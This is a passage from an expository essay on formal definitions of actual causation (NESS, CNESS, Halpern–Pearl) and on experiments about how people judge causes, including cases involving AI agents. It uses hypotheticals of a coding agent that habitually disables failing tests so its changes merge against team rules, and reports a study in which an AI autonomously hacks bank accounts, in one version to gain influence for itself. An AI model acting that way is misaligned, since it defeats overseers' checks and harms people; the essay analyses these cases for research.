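In running case 2, R1 = 1 is sufficient for Merge = 1 and the empty set is not, so the first reviewer's approval is a direct NESS cause. The second reviewer's approval is one too, for the same reason. Under NESS each approval is a full cause, whereas under the modified Halpern–Pearl version each is only part of one. If we add a variable for "merged on the second approval alone", the second approval is no longer a cause under NESS or part of one under the modified version.

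The two companies that polluted the river also raise the question of which facts may go into the set. Wright discusses a similar case. Beckers's definition, like the modified version, counts only the larger polluter as a cause, because its 100 kilograms were enough alone. But if this company dumped 100 kilograms, it also dumped at least 20. If we allow that weaker fact into the set, the other company's 60 kilograms become a necessary element of it, and the smaller polluter becomes a cause. Beckers's definition excludes the weaker fact because it uses only the exact values of variables, though the result may be unfair.

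In *A scalable approach to causal responsibility*, Dyrkolbotn gives a case that he thinks NESS gets wrong. One dose of a poison is deadly. Two doses of its antidote are also deadly and fail to counter the poison. Bill receives all three doses. The two doses of antidote are sufficient for his liver to fail, so the poison is not a NESS cause, although Dyrkolbotn believes it contributed.

### Where plain NESS goes too far

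If Suzy had not thrown her rock, Billy's would have shattered the bottle. In that situation, ST = 0 is sufficient for SH = 0. SH = 0 and BT = 1 are together sufficient for BH = 1, but BT = 1 alone is not, since Suzy's rock could have arrived first. BH = 1 is sufficient for BS = 1. A chain of direct NESS causes therefore leads from Suzy's not throwing to the shattering.

So Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering if she throws, and her not throwing is a cause if she doesn't. Beckers calls the second result unacceptable. By the same reasoning, if agent A had never run its job, its inaction would have been a cause of the loss that B brought about.

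Causal chains are a problem for the NESS test, much as they were for Lewis. In Ned Hall's example, a hiker ducks under a boulder and walks on. This can be modelled with Ducks = Boulder and Survives = Ducks or not Boulder. The boulder is sufficient for ducking and ducking is sufficient for survival, so the boulder is a NESS cause of survival, even though the hiker would have survived without it.

### Adding a difference

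A natural remedy is to require that the cause made some difference. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens turns out to do this. Under their definition, C = c is a cause of E = e if it is a NESS cause and C could have taken some other value that would not have been a NESS cause of E = e. Neither the boulder nor Suzy's not throwing meets this condition.

But Suzy's throw also fails the definition, because not throwing would also have been a NESS cause of the shattering. The definition therefore gives the wrong verdict in ordinary cases of preemption. Beckers and Vennekens defended such verdicts in cases of early preemption by appealing to probability, and later also appealed to timing for late preemption.

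Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, takes account of the route by which a cause acts. A path is the list of variables between the cause and the outcome, and a direct cause acts along the empty path. C = c is a CNESS cause of E = e when two conditions hold:

1. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path p.
2. For some other value c′, if we set C to c′, then C = c′ is not a NESS cause of E = e along p or along any path made up only of variables in p.

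A cause must therefore make a difference to how the outcome came about, but the outcome may have been coming anyway.

Beckers applies this to an example from Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, and his supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The equations are Supervisor = not Trainee and Victim = Trainee or Supervisor, where Victim = 1 means the victim dies. The trainee's shot is a direct NESS cause of the death, so its path is empty. If he hadn't fired, his failure to fire would also have been a NESS cause, but only through the supervisor's shot. Since the supervisor isn't on the empty path, the trainee's shot is a CNESS cause, though it isn't a cause under the Beckers–Vennekens definition.

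In running case 1, the calculation has one more variable on the path:

1. A = 1 causes DA = 1, which causes Loss = 1. The path p contains only DA.
2. If we set A to 0, DA becomes 0, DB becomes 1 and Loss is still 1. A = 0 is now a NESS cause of the loss, along the path from DA to DB.
3. DB is not in p. A = 0 doesn't cause the loss directly, or through DA alone, because DB = 1 is sufficient without DA = 0. Agent A's job is therefore a CNESS cause.

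The condition also gives the right answer if A never runs its job. A's inaction would then lead to the loss along the path through DA and DB. Running the job would also have led to the loss, but through DA alone, which is part of that path, so the inaction is not a CNESS cause.

In running case 2, if R1 were 0, R1 = 0 would not be a NESS cause of the merge, since R2 = 1 is sufficient by itself. Each approval is therefore a CNESS cause.

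Whether an event is a CNESS cause still depends on the choice of variables. Flipping Hall's railway switch is not a CNESS cause of the train's arrival if a single variable records the track, but it is if each track has its own variable, because the two routes then differ. CNESS also cannot distinguish the trainee story from Hitchcock's bodyguard story, because the two have the same equations and actual values. The antidote is therefore a CNESS cause of the victim's survival.

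### NESS, CNESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl version

But-for dependence is enough for causation under all three definitions. For NESS, this follows from a theorem by Beckers and Vennekens, which states that E = e depends on C = c exactly when C = c is a NESS cause of E = e and some other value of C would have been a NESS cause of a different value of E. The but-for test therefore adds a very strong difference-making condition to NESS.

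Not every formal version of NESS has this property. Suppose the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. The death depends on the supervisor's shot, but Halpern's 2008 version of NESS doesn't count the shot as a cause. The victim dies in every context of that model, so the empty set is already sufficient for the death and nothing can be a necessary addition to it. Beckers takes this as conclusive evidence that Halpern's version doesn't correctly formalise Wright's test.

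The definitions divide on whether a cause must make a difference, and on what it must make a difference to.

| | NESS | CNESS | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cause must make a difference | No | Yes, to the route | Yes, to the outcome with some facts held fixed |
| Agent A's job, case 1 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Each approval, case 2 | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
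| The boulder, for the hiker's survival | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

In one of Beckers's models, an event is a cause under a Halpern–Pearl definition but not under NESS. The equations are E = (C and D) or A, and A = not D, with C = 1 and D = 0. We can read this as a variant of the story of the unfired gun. A loader loads a gun (C = 1), the gunman doesn't fire it (D = 0), a sniper shoots the prisoner because the gunman hasn't fired (A = 1), and the prisoner dies (E = 1).

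Loading the gun is not a NESS cause of death, because C = 1 and D = 0 are not sufficient for E = 1, and A = 1 is sufficient without them. It is not a CNESS cause either, since every CNESS cause is a NESS cause. But it is a cause under the updated 2005 version, which lets us suppose that the gunman fired. In that case, the sniper holds back and the prisoner dies only if the gun is loaded. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) shows that under the modified version, loading the gun and the gunman's not firing are together a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if the gunman had fired an empty gun.

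That is a strange reason to involve the loader, whose gun played no part in the killing. The verdict also depends on details that seem irrelevant. Under the modified version, loading the gun is not part of a cause if the sniper acts independently, or if the gunman holds back because the sniper is going to shoot. It is part of a cause only if the sniper shoots because the gunman held back. Under NESS and CNESS, loading the unfired gun is not a cause in any of these cases.

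The opposite disagreement arises when one agent follows another's orders. In an example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified version, the leader is the only cause, because without him nobody would have fired. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". Under NESS and CNESS, each member's shot is a cause.

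The same thing happens in running case 2 if the second reviewer copies the first, so that R2 = R1. Only the first reviewer, whose correction would have kept the fault out, is then a cause under the modified version. Under NESS, the second reviewer also counts as a cause, because their approval was enough for the merge. A team may prefer the modified version if it wants the quickest repair, but it has reason to prefer NESS if it is asking who contributed.

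The two traditions are closer than these disputes suggest. Beckers proves that, when the outcome is one variable taking one value, the modified version is a kind of NESS definition with a weaker notion of sufficiency. In this weaker sense, a set of variables is sufficient if fixing its values in the actual context produces the outcome when every other variable follows its equation, even if the outcome would not occur for some other values of those variables. The original and updated versions have no such equivalent among the twelve definitions he constructs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "sufficient", which Halpern accused Wright of leaving undefined.

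### A program for computational ethics

Sarmiento and colleagues have turned Wright's test into a program for computational ethics, the field that tries to build moral rules into automated decisions. They use an action language, which describes how events change a state over time, and translate it into a logic program. Given an initial state, a description of the possible events and a list of timed actions, the program computes the direct NESS causes of a fact, its NESS causes through longer chains, and the actual causes of an event, which are the NESS causes of the conditions that triggered it. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program finds all the causes under their definitions and no others.

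Their main example has two factories, one making speakers and the other making medicines, whose waste can leave a village without drinking water. Either factory's waste is enough to cause this harm. If both factories start production together, the program identifies both decisions as causes. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only its decision is a cause, because the later discharge reaches a lake that is already too polluted to treat. The program treats an event as a cause only of changes it actually made to the state. On the same principle, agent B's job in running case 1 would have no effect, since the folder was already gone at 12:05.

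The program implements plain NESS, without the difference-making condition of CNESS. It assumes that time passes in steps and that events have no random effects, and it does not yet cover prevention, where one event stops another. Sarmiento and colleagues chose NESS partly because they wanted a factual inquiry into causes, separate from any judgment about who is responsible. They also object to the strange scenarios that serve as Halpern–Pearl witnesses, because these scenarios violate the model's own equations.

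## How norms and expectations enter a causal test

Sarmiento and colleagues hoped to identify causes without judging anyone's conduct. This is difficult when two cases have the same equations but seem to need different verdicts. In running case 2, Merge = R1 or R2, and both R1 and R2 are 1. In the unneeded antidote case, Survive = N or Antidote, where N = 1 means no poison, and both N and Antidote are 1. Each approval seems to be a cause of the merge, or at least part of one, but few people would say that the antidote saved someone who was never poisoned.

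The equations and actual values cannot distinguish these two cases, just as they could not distinguish agent A from Hitchcock's bodyguard. According to Jenn McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, either our intuition about one of the cases is mistaken, or the model is unsuitable for at least one of them, even though everything it implies is true.

### Ranking worlds by normality

In 2008 Halpern proposed adding information about what normally happens. He ranks each world (a complete assignment of values to the variables) by how normal it is, with 0 for the most normal worlds and higher numbers for less normal ones. He then adds to AC2 the requirement that the witness, the imagined world in which the outcome does not occur, be at least as normal as the actual world.

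The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to change the exceptional steps that led to it and leave the routine ones alone. In Halpern's example, a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. We call the traffic the cause, not his failure to leave at 5:20.

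Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world. Under that requirement, nobody's vote would be a cause of a 6–5 victory if all voting patterns were equally normal.

His sample ranking for the antidote doesn't quite work. It gives rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world has only the antidote and the witness has only the poison, so both have rank 1 and the rule allows the witness. To exclude it, we would have to rank poisoning as less normal than giving an antidote.

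Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, avoid this by letting some worlds be incomparable in normality. If people typically put neither substance in coffee, the actual world and the witness are each less typical than the other in one respect. Neither is at least as normal as the other, so the rule excludes the witness and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, and Halpern and Hitchcock accept this.

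The verdict on the reviewers changes if we assume that reviewers normally reject faulty changes. Halpern and Hitchcock use the updated 2005 definition, which lets us test one approval while assuming the other was not given.

| Candidate cause | Actual world | Witness | More normal world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | Both approve the fault | Both reject it | Witness | Cause |
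| Antidote | Antidote, no poison | Poison, no antidote | Neither | Not a cause |

The equations and the counterfactuals they imply are the same in both cases. The ranking only limits which of those counterfactuals can show that something is a cause.

In Hitchcock's variant, someone adds poison only because the antidote is already there. The actual world contains both substances and the witness contains only the poison, so the witness looks more normal, which would make the antidote a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock respond by ranking the ways in which the poisoning could depend on the antidote. Never adding poison is the most typical, adding it only after an antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness has the least typical pattern, so the two worlds are again incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. This is the expected verdict, but the example is weak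 evidence for the theory because they reach it only by rejecting a ranking that they admit seems reasonable at first.

One of the paper's referees worried that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. In running case 1, suppose agent A's deletion job runs every day, as it should. A world in which A does not run and B deletes nothing is less normal than what happened, so the rule excludes it as a witness. A's job therefore does not count as a cause of the loss, even though it deleted the folder. Halpern and Hitchcock reply to worries of this kind that actual causation need not be as objective as the equations, but that will not satisfy an engineer who only wants to know which job removed the files.

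### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to grade causes. An event may have several witnesses, and they grade it by the most normal one, its "best witness". They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause when its best witness is more normal than those of other candidate causes. This grade differs from the degree of responsibility, which depends on the number of changes, regardless of how normal they are.

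In one of their examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum on a ship. The fire destroys the ship, the insurer suffers a large loss, and an executive of the insurer kills himself. Five unusual conditions made this possible: the match, rum near it, other flammable material near the rum, the insurance policy and the executive's mental instability. The match and the financial loss are both but-for causes of the suicide, but they receive different grades:

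- **The match.** The suicide depends on the match only if the other four unusual conditions hold. The best witness therefore contains four unusual conditions, one fewer than the actual world.
- **The financial loss.** The suicide depends on the loss as long as the executive is unstable. The best witness contains only that one unusual condition.

The loss is therefore a much better cause than the match, though the match still counts as one. Causation weakens along the chain because the earlier event needed more unusual circumstances to have its effect, not because of the number of steps in itself.

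The same method explains why people say that a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen. A world without oxygen is far less normal than the actual one, so oxygen has no acceptable witness. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the presence of oxygen could count as a cause.

### Causation by omission

A homeowner asks a gardener to water some plants. The gardener forgets and the plants die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. If the model has a variable for whether each of them waters the plants, both omissions pass the but-for test and are therefore causes under all the main definitions. Yet people usually consider only the gardener's failure a cause.

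Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a neighbour does not water the flowers, and find four positions among philosophers:

- Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes.
- Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes.
- Dowe and Hall give them a secondary kind of causal status.
- McGrath holds that an omission is a cause only if the person was supposed to act.

All four are compatible with the same equation, Death = Hot and not Watered. Halpern and Hitchcock represent them as different rankings of worlds by normality. If doing nothing is always more normal than acting, the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers is less normal than the actual one, and no omission is a cause. But it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing. Someone who survives poison gas by holding her breath may have done something or merely failed to breathe. If watering is as normal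 as cool weather, the omission is as good a cause as the heat, but so is the inaction of every other neighbour. If the world with watering ranks below the one with cool weather, but no lower than the actual world, omissions have a secondary status as causes.

McGrath's position gives the most natural answer about the Queen. The gardener was supposed to water the plants, so a world in which the gardener waters them is at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which the Queen waters a stranger's plants is less normal than the actual one.

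Halpern works this out for a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 is responsible for a patient called Billy but forgets to treat him, and Billy stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him. Halpern ranks the worlds as follows:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor has the case, and none treats Billy | 0 |
| One doctor has the case and treats Billy | 1 |
| One doctor has the case, and none treats Billy | 2 |
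| One doctor has the case, and a different one treats Billy | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. The witness for doctor 1 has rank 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3, so the other doctors' omissions are not causes. We could not get this result by labelling treatment by doctor 7 as far-fetched in every context, because that treatment would be expected if doctor 7 had the case.

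The same ranking works for a monitoring agent. Suppose 100 agents can block a faulty database command, but only one has the job of checking commands. If a faulty command goes through, the monitor's failure to block it is a cause, but the other 99 agents' inaction is not. If no agent has that job, the actual world has rank 0 and no agent's inaction is a cause. The designer's failure to appoint a monitor might be a cause, but only if the model includes that decision and we regard appointing a monitor as normal.

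The case of a monitor that everyone knows to be unreliable is less clear. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but has a reputation for forgetting. They guessed that people would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a person. By the same reasoning, the team that relied on such a monitor would share in causing the error.

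Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, avoid the question by separating causal responsibility from "strategic" responsibility, which concerns the choices an agent had. They hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. A doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death instead bears strategic responsibility. On this approach, the monitor could be responsible for failing to stop the error without having caused it. The problem of the Queen is then no longer a problem about causation, but we still need to decide which of the agents who could have acted should answer for not acting.

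### Three senses of "normal"

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, distinguish several kinds of norm:

- **Statistical norms** concern how often something happens.
- **Moral and legal norms**, including the policies of institutions, concern what people ought to do.
- **Norms of proper functioning** concern how a heart, an engine or another working part is supposed to behave. A faulty engine does nothing immoral, but it falls short of a standard.

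Hitchcock and Knobe think that people combine these kinds of norms into a single judgment of how normal something is, partly because each kind is a rough guide to the others. Combining them can mislead people. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if the common way must be the correct one.

In a story that Joshua Knobe and a colleague used in an experiment, the norm for what people usually do conflicts with the norm for what they are allowed to do. A university department lets its assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but forbids professors to do so, though both groups usually take them. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none when the receptionist needs to write down a message. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant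 did, so the policy seems to have mattered more than how common each act was.

Suppose a coding agent often switches off failing tests so that its changes will merge, although its team forbids this. One day a serious fault gets through because the relevant test is off. The actual world is more normal than one in which the agent leaves the test on if normality is judged by frequency, but less normal if it is judged by the team's rule. Halpern and Hitchcock allow conflicting norms to make two worlds incomparable, but the witness would then fail their requirement that it be at least as normal as the actual world, and the agent's act would not be a cause. Someone has to decide that the rule outweighs the habit, or an agent that broke the rule often enough would no longer count as causing the harm. Proper functioning may not settle the matter, because whether the agent is working correctly depends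 on whether its purpose is to get changes merged or to produce reliable code.

We must also be able to tell whether someone broke the norm without already knowing what caused the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a ban on taking pens meets this condition, but a rule against causing problems does not. For the same reason, an instruction to do no harm cannot help us decide whether an agent caused a particular harm.

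### Whether norms belong in causation at all

One objection to using norms in a causal test is that causation should not depend on anyone's values. Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to complain that their account makes causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, adds that several sets of norms may apply to one event. Causation then depends on our purposes if we use them to choose a set, and it still depends on human conventions if we make it relative to each set.

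One reply is that being a cause is different from being selected as the cause. On this view, the professor and the assistant both caused the problem, and norms only affect which of them we mention. Mill took the whole set of conditions to be the cause and held that we have no right to single out one of them, and Lewis also declined to single one out. Ned Hall wrote in 2004 that a complete list of a fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood, though by 2007 he was using defaults in his own theory. The reply works well for oxygen, which most people would accept as a cause once someone pointed it out, but less well for the unneeded antidote, which most people don't regard as a cause.

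Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms are part of actual causation, but they treat the causal model itself as objective. Once we have chosen suitable variables, how each would respond to an intervention is a matter of fact, which the model's equations describe. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), their companion paper, calls the causal model the "objective core of causation". Actual causation is a further judgment about a particular outcome, often made to decide who was responsible.

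Hitchcock and Knobe defend this selectivity by appealing to the purpose of the concept of actual causation. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the second alternative is worth considering. Norms determine which alternatives are relevant, so judgments of actual causation help us identify things we might sensibly change. They argue that without this selectivity, we could manage with the equations alone.

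McDonald agrees that norms can guide which alternatives people consider, but not that they are part of causation itself. On her view, which she calls causal relativism, one event causes another relative to a set of possibilities. If the professor could have not taken the pen and the assistant's act is fixed, the professor is a cause. If we reverse these assumptions, the assistant is. Both relations exist whatever anyone thinks, and norms explain why we are interested in the first. She also doubts that we have the concept of causation because it helps us choose interventions. It may come from how people learn about causes in single episodes, by noticing what touched what and what happened first.

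In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue that the problem of identical equations comes from models that leave out too much. On their view, a suitable model must include enough events to capture the essential structure of the case. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a remedy of this kind for the antidote and call it "arguably preferable". Let Neutralised = Poison and Antidote, and let Survive = Neutralised or not Poison. Because there was no poison to neutralise, the antidote is then not a cause, even without a ranking. McDonald objects that Blanchard and Schaffer don't explain which structure is essential, and proposes a more exact rule about which intermediate variables a model must include.

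Halpern and Hitchcock's other argument for norms is that people can agree on the equations and still disagree about whether an omission is a cause. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Enno Fischer thinks that a version of Blanchard and Schaffer's reply threatens this argument too, if it is a claim about how people actually reason, because people who disagree about a cause may be using different models. But a more detailed model does not obviously help with the gardener and the Queen, since the plants depended on both omissions in the same way. We could leave the Queen out of the model, but our reason would be that nobody expected her to water the plants.

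## How people judge causes, including when an AI is involved

Part of Halpern and Hitchcock's case rests on what people actually call a cause, which psychologists can test. Many of the experiments build on the story of the professor and the assistant who take the last pens, from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). People who think an act killed ten children will naturally think it was wrong. Knobe and Fraser argued that the influence can also run the other way, with people first deciding that an act was wrong and then concluding that it caused the harm.

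Later versions of the story separate what the rules allow from what people usually do. If the department allows professors to take pens too, people are less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem and, as Halpern and Hitchcock report, more inclined to say that the assistant did. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes another version, in which professors always take pens although the rules forbid it, while assistants may take them but never do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, even though the assistant's act was the unusual one. People would probably judge the coding agent that habitually switches off failing tests in the same way, giving the team's rule more weight than the agent's habit.

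The normality of one event also affects how strongly people judge another to be a cause. In an experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game only if his coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a set number. He gets heads and a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when the number to beat was 11, which made a winning roll unlikely, than when it was 2. This difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice would have been enough for a win.

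### When either event is enough

Icard and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people imagine alternative cases, and imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. Let C be the event in question, A the other event, and P(C) and P(A) how normal each is, treated as probabilities. When people imagine a case without C, they check whether C was necessary for the outcome. When they imagine a case with C, they check whether C is sufficient for it. The strength of C as a cause is the average of the two, weighted by how often people imagine each case:

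Strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

If the outcome requires both C and A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), since C produces the outcome only when A also occurs. The strength of C is then 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A). Suppose P(A) is 0.8. A normal C, with P(C) = 0.9, has a strength of 0.82, while an abnormal C, with P(C) = 0.1, has a strength of 0.98. If C is normal but P(A) falls to 0.1, the strength of C drops to 0.19, as it did for the coin.

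If both events occur and either would have been enough to cause the outcome, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. The causal strength of C is then P(C), whatever the value of P(A). This leads to a previously untested prediction that, when either event is enough, breaking a norm should make an event seem less of a cause.

Icard and colleagues tested it with 480 online workers in the United States, of whom 426 passed the comprehension questions. Each read one of four stories about Suzy, who always follows the rules, and Billy, who follows them only in some versions. In one story, both enter a room with a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector responds to a single person or only when two are present, and Billy either is supposed to be there or has been told to stay out. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment,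 with 370 people after exclusions, used unlikely events instead of forbidden ones.

| | Norm followed | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, both events needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rule, either event enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Likelihood, both events needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Likelihood, either event enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The prediction held for both kinds of norm, though the drop was smaller than the corresponding rise in each experiment.

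Running case 2 has the either-enough structure. Suppose that the second reviewer had no authority to approve changes. If people judge the case as they judged Billy, they will rate this reviewer's approval as less of a cause than an authorised one. A team that asks its members who caused a faulty merge may therefore be too lenient on the reviewer who broke the rules. The lower rating does not follow from any of the formal definitions so far, or from Halpern and Hitchcock's grades. The two approvals always get the same grade, because the only witness for each is the world in which both reviewers reject the change.

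### Imagined alternatives or blame

Why do norms have this effect at all? One answer is Kahneman's idea that people mentally undo the exceptional event. As *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts, he and Amos Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, killed when a drugged teenager's truck hit his car, and participants tended to pick out the abnormal causes. Other psychologists think that people asked about causes are really answering a question about blame. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, distinguish four views:

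- **Counterfactual.** A broken norm makes people imagine the agent obeying it, and they notice that the harm would then not have happened.
- **Pragmatic.** People take "Did Mark cause the accident?" to mean "Should Mark answer for the accident?"
- **Responsibility.** The ordinary word "cause" partly means "is responsible for", so people who rate a rule-breaker higher are using it correctly.
- **Bias.** The word is purely descriptive, but people want to blame a rule-breaker and exaggerate the causal role to justify doing so.

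The lower ratings in the either-enough stories are hard to explain by blame. When one person is enough to set off the detector, people rate Billy as less of a cause if he was told to avoid the room than if he was expected there, even though he is more at fault. Blame also has little bearing on the results with dice. Gill and colleagues tested another prediction of the counterfactual measure. When the outcome needs both events, the gap between an abnormal C and a normal one is proportional to 1 − P(A), so it should widen when A is abnormal too. According to the summary in Ethical Psychology (2021), they found this pattern for moral offences, such as stealing a library book, and for machine parts that malfunctioned.

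Güver and Kneer's own evidence suggests the opposite. In their first experiment, with 195 participants, Mark is smoking at a festival when Lauren, a colleague of the organisers, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It ignites when it reaches his cigarette and injures several people. In one version, Mark breaks no rule. In the others, he breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or ignores a request that everyone wear a green cap. The clothing rules have nothing to do with the fire, yet breaking them raised his causal rating by about 0.6 standard deviations for going topless and 0.45 for the missing cap. Breaking the smoking ban raised it by about 1.0.

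This result is hard to explain on the counterfactual view, because people would still have been hurt if Mark had worn the cap. It is also hard to explain on the responsibility view, since a missing cap gives no good reason to hold him responsible for burns. In a second experiment, 287 people read the version without a rule and one of the others side by side. The effects of the two clothing rules almost vanished, which suggests that people did not regard those rules as relevant once they noticed the difference. But the smoking ban still raised the rating by 0.7 standard deviations. Most people apparently think that breaking a relevant rule bears on causation, so defenders of the bias view cannot easily dismiss the whole effect as a mistake.

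Güver and Kneer ran five experiments with 2,688 people. In a combined analysis of two of them, differences in blame statistically accounted for the effect of norms on causal ratings. This does not show that people judge blame first, because the same participants gave both ratings and their causal judgments could equally have raised their blame. Blame also depends on imagined alternatives. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) gave people group tasks in which some members all had to succeed while others could substitute for one another. Blame depended on how many ways a member could have become decisive for the result. A theory that explains causal judgments by blame may therefore still need counterfactuals to explain blame.

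The two sets of experiments also used different causal structures. The injuries at the festival needed both the powder and the cigarette, and in that case the blame and imagined-alternatives accounts both predict that breaking a relevant rule raises the rating. A better test would be a story in which either act is enough and the agent breaks a silly rule. The bias view predicts that breaking it would raise the agent's rating, while Icard and colleagues' measure predicts a lower rating if the breach makes the act seem less normal. For now, blame better explains the green cap result, and imagined alternatives better explain the motion detector result. Icard and colleagues allow that both processes may be at work.

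Conversation may also influence causal judgments. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) considers a speaker who wants to help a listener control an outcome. If the outcome requires both a normal and an abnormal event, the abnormal one is more useful to mention, whereas the normal one is more useful if either event is enough. This account matches the pattern of ratings without appealing to blame, though its proponents think it is compatible with the idea that people imagine alternatives.

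### Colliding balls

Counterfactual thinking is easier to isolate in judgments about physical events, because people don't assign blame to objects. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, asked people how far one ball had caused another to go through a gate or miss it. Their model removes the first ball and simulates where the second would have gone. The more likely it is that the outcome would have been different, the higher the causal rating the model predicts.

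The strongest evidence came from pairs of clips that showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without the first ball. People's ratings differed greatly within these pairs, so they could not have been judging only by what they saw. The model also fitted the ratings better than a rival model based on features of the actual events. In another experiment, reported in *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded where people looked while they judged such collisions. People looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the first.

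MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* distinguishes whether a cause changed the outcome from whether it changed how the outcome came about. The model uses both, because the first alone would repeat the but-for test's mistake in cases of preemption. Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle shatters, since a different rock would have shattered it a moment later, but it does make a difference to how. CNESS also requires a difference to the route, but it gives a yes-or-no verdict, while in this model the difference contributes to a graded rating.

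Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, extends the model to omissions and to people's behaviour. He says that to simulate an alternative, a person needs a mental model of how things work, a way to change something in it, and the ability to work out the consequences. Most people have an adequate mental model of colliding balls but may have a much poorer one of an AI agent, so their answers about what would have happened without the agent may be less reliable.

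### Intention, foresight and order

When people judge whether a human act caused an outcome, they also consider the person's intentions. In 2008 David Lagnado and Shelley Channon studied chains of events that combined human acts and physical events. Participants rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal, and more blameworthy, than unintentional acts or physical events.

In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) found that when someone neither foresaw nor intended an effect, people were less willing to call that person its cause if the effect was bad. They suggest that people are reluctant to hold someone responsible for mere bad luck. If people exaggerated causes only to justify their anger at a bad result, they should have been more willing to call the person the cause when the effect was bad.

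The order of events also affects causal judgments, and it can outweigh a but-for judgment. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged two people whose acts led, one after the other, to a victim's death. They estimated a 14.8% chance that the victim would have died without the first person and a 22.6% chance without the second. Although the first person therefore seemed slightly more necessary, participants tended to rate the second as more of a cause and more to blame.

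### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) puts an AI system into such a chain. In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, which loses millions of dollars. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100.

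| | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| How far it caused the losses | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| Blame | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| How far it could foresee them | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| How likely the losses were without it | 16.1 | 38.3 |

The AI acted last and was the only one to break the law or choose the harmful means, so this study alone cannot show which of these facts mattered. In their written explanations, participants mentioned intention and foresight most often (26%), then autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

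The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. At the low level of agency, the user explicitly tells it to break into the bank's accounts. The medium level repeats the first story. At the high level, Brown only mentions his political plans, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to get some. At the low level, participants gave the user a causal rating of 82.0 and the AI 62.2. The order reversed at the medium level, with 50.9 for the user and 79.5 for the AI, and the ratings were almost the same at the high level, at 48.0 and 78.1. The ratings apparently depended on who chose the crime, and whether the AI also chose its own goal made little difference.

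The low-agency result is unexpected, because the AI still acts last and still breaks the law. When two people are involved, participants usually give the higher causal rating to the one who carries out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. They tested this in a third study by swapping the roles, so that an AI instructs Brown and he does the hacking. The table shows the causal ratings from the second and third studies.

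| Story | Instructor | Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| User tells AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| AI tells user to hack the bank | 56.3 | 84.4 |
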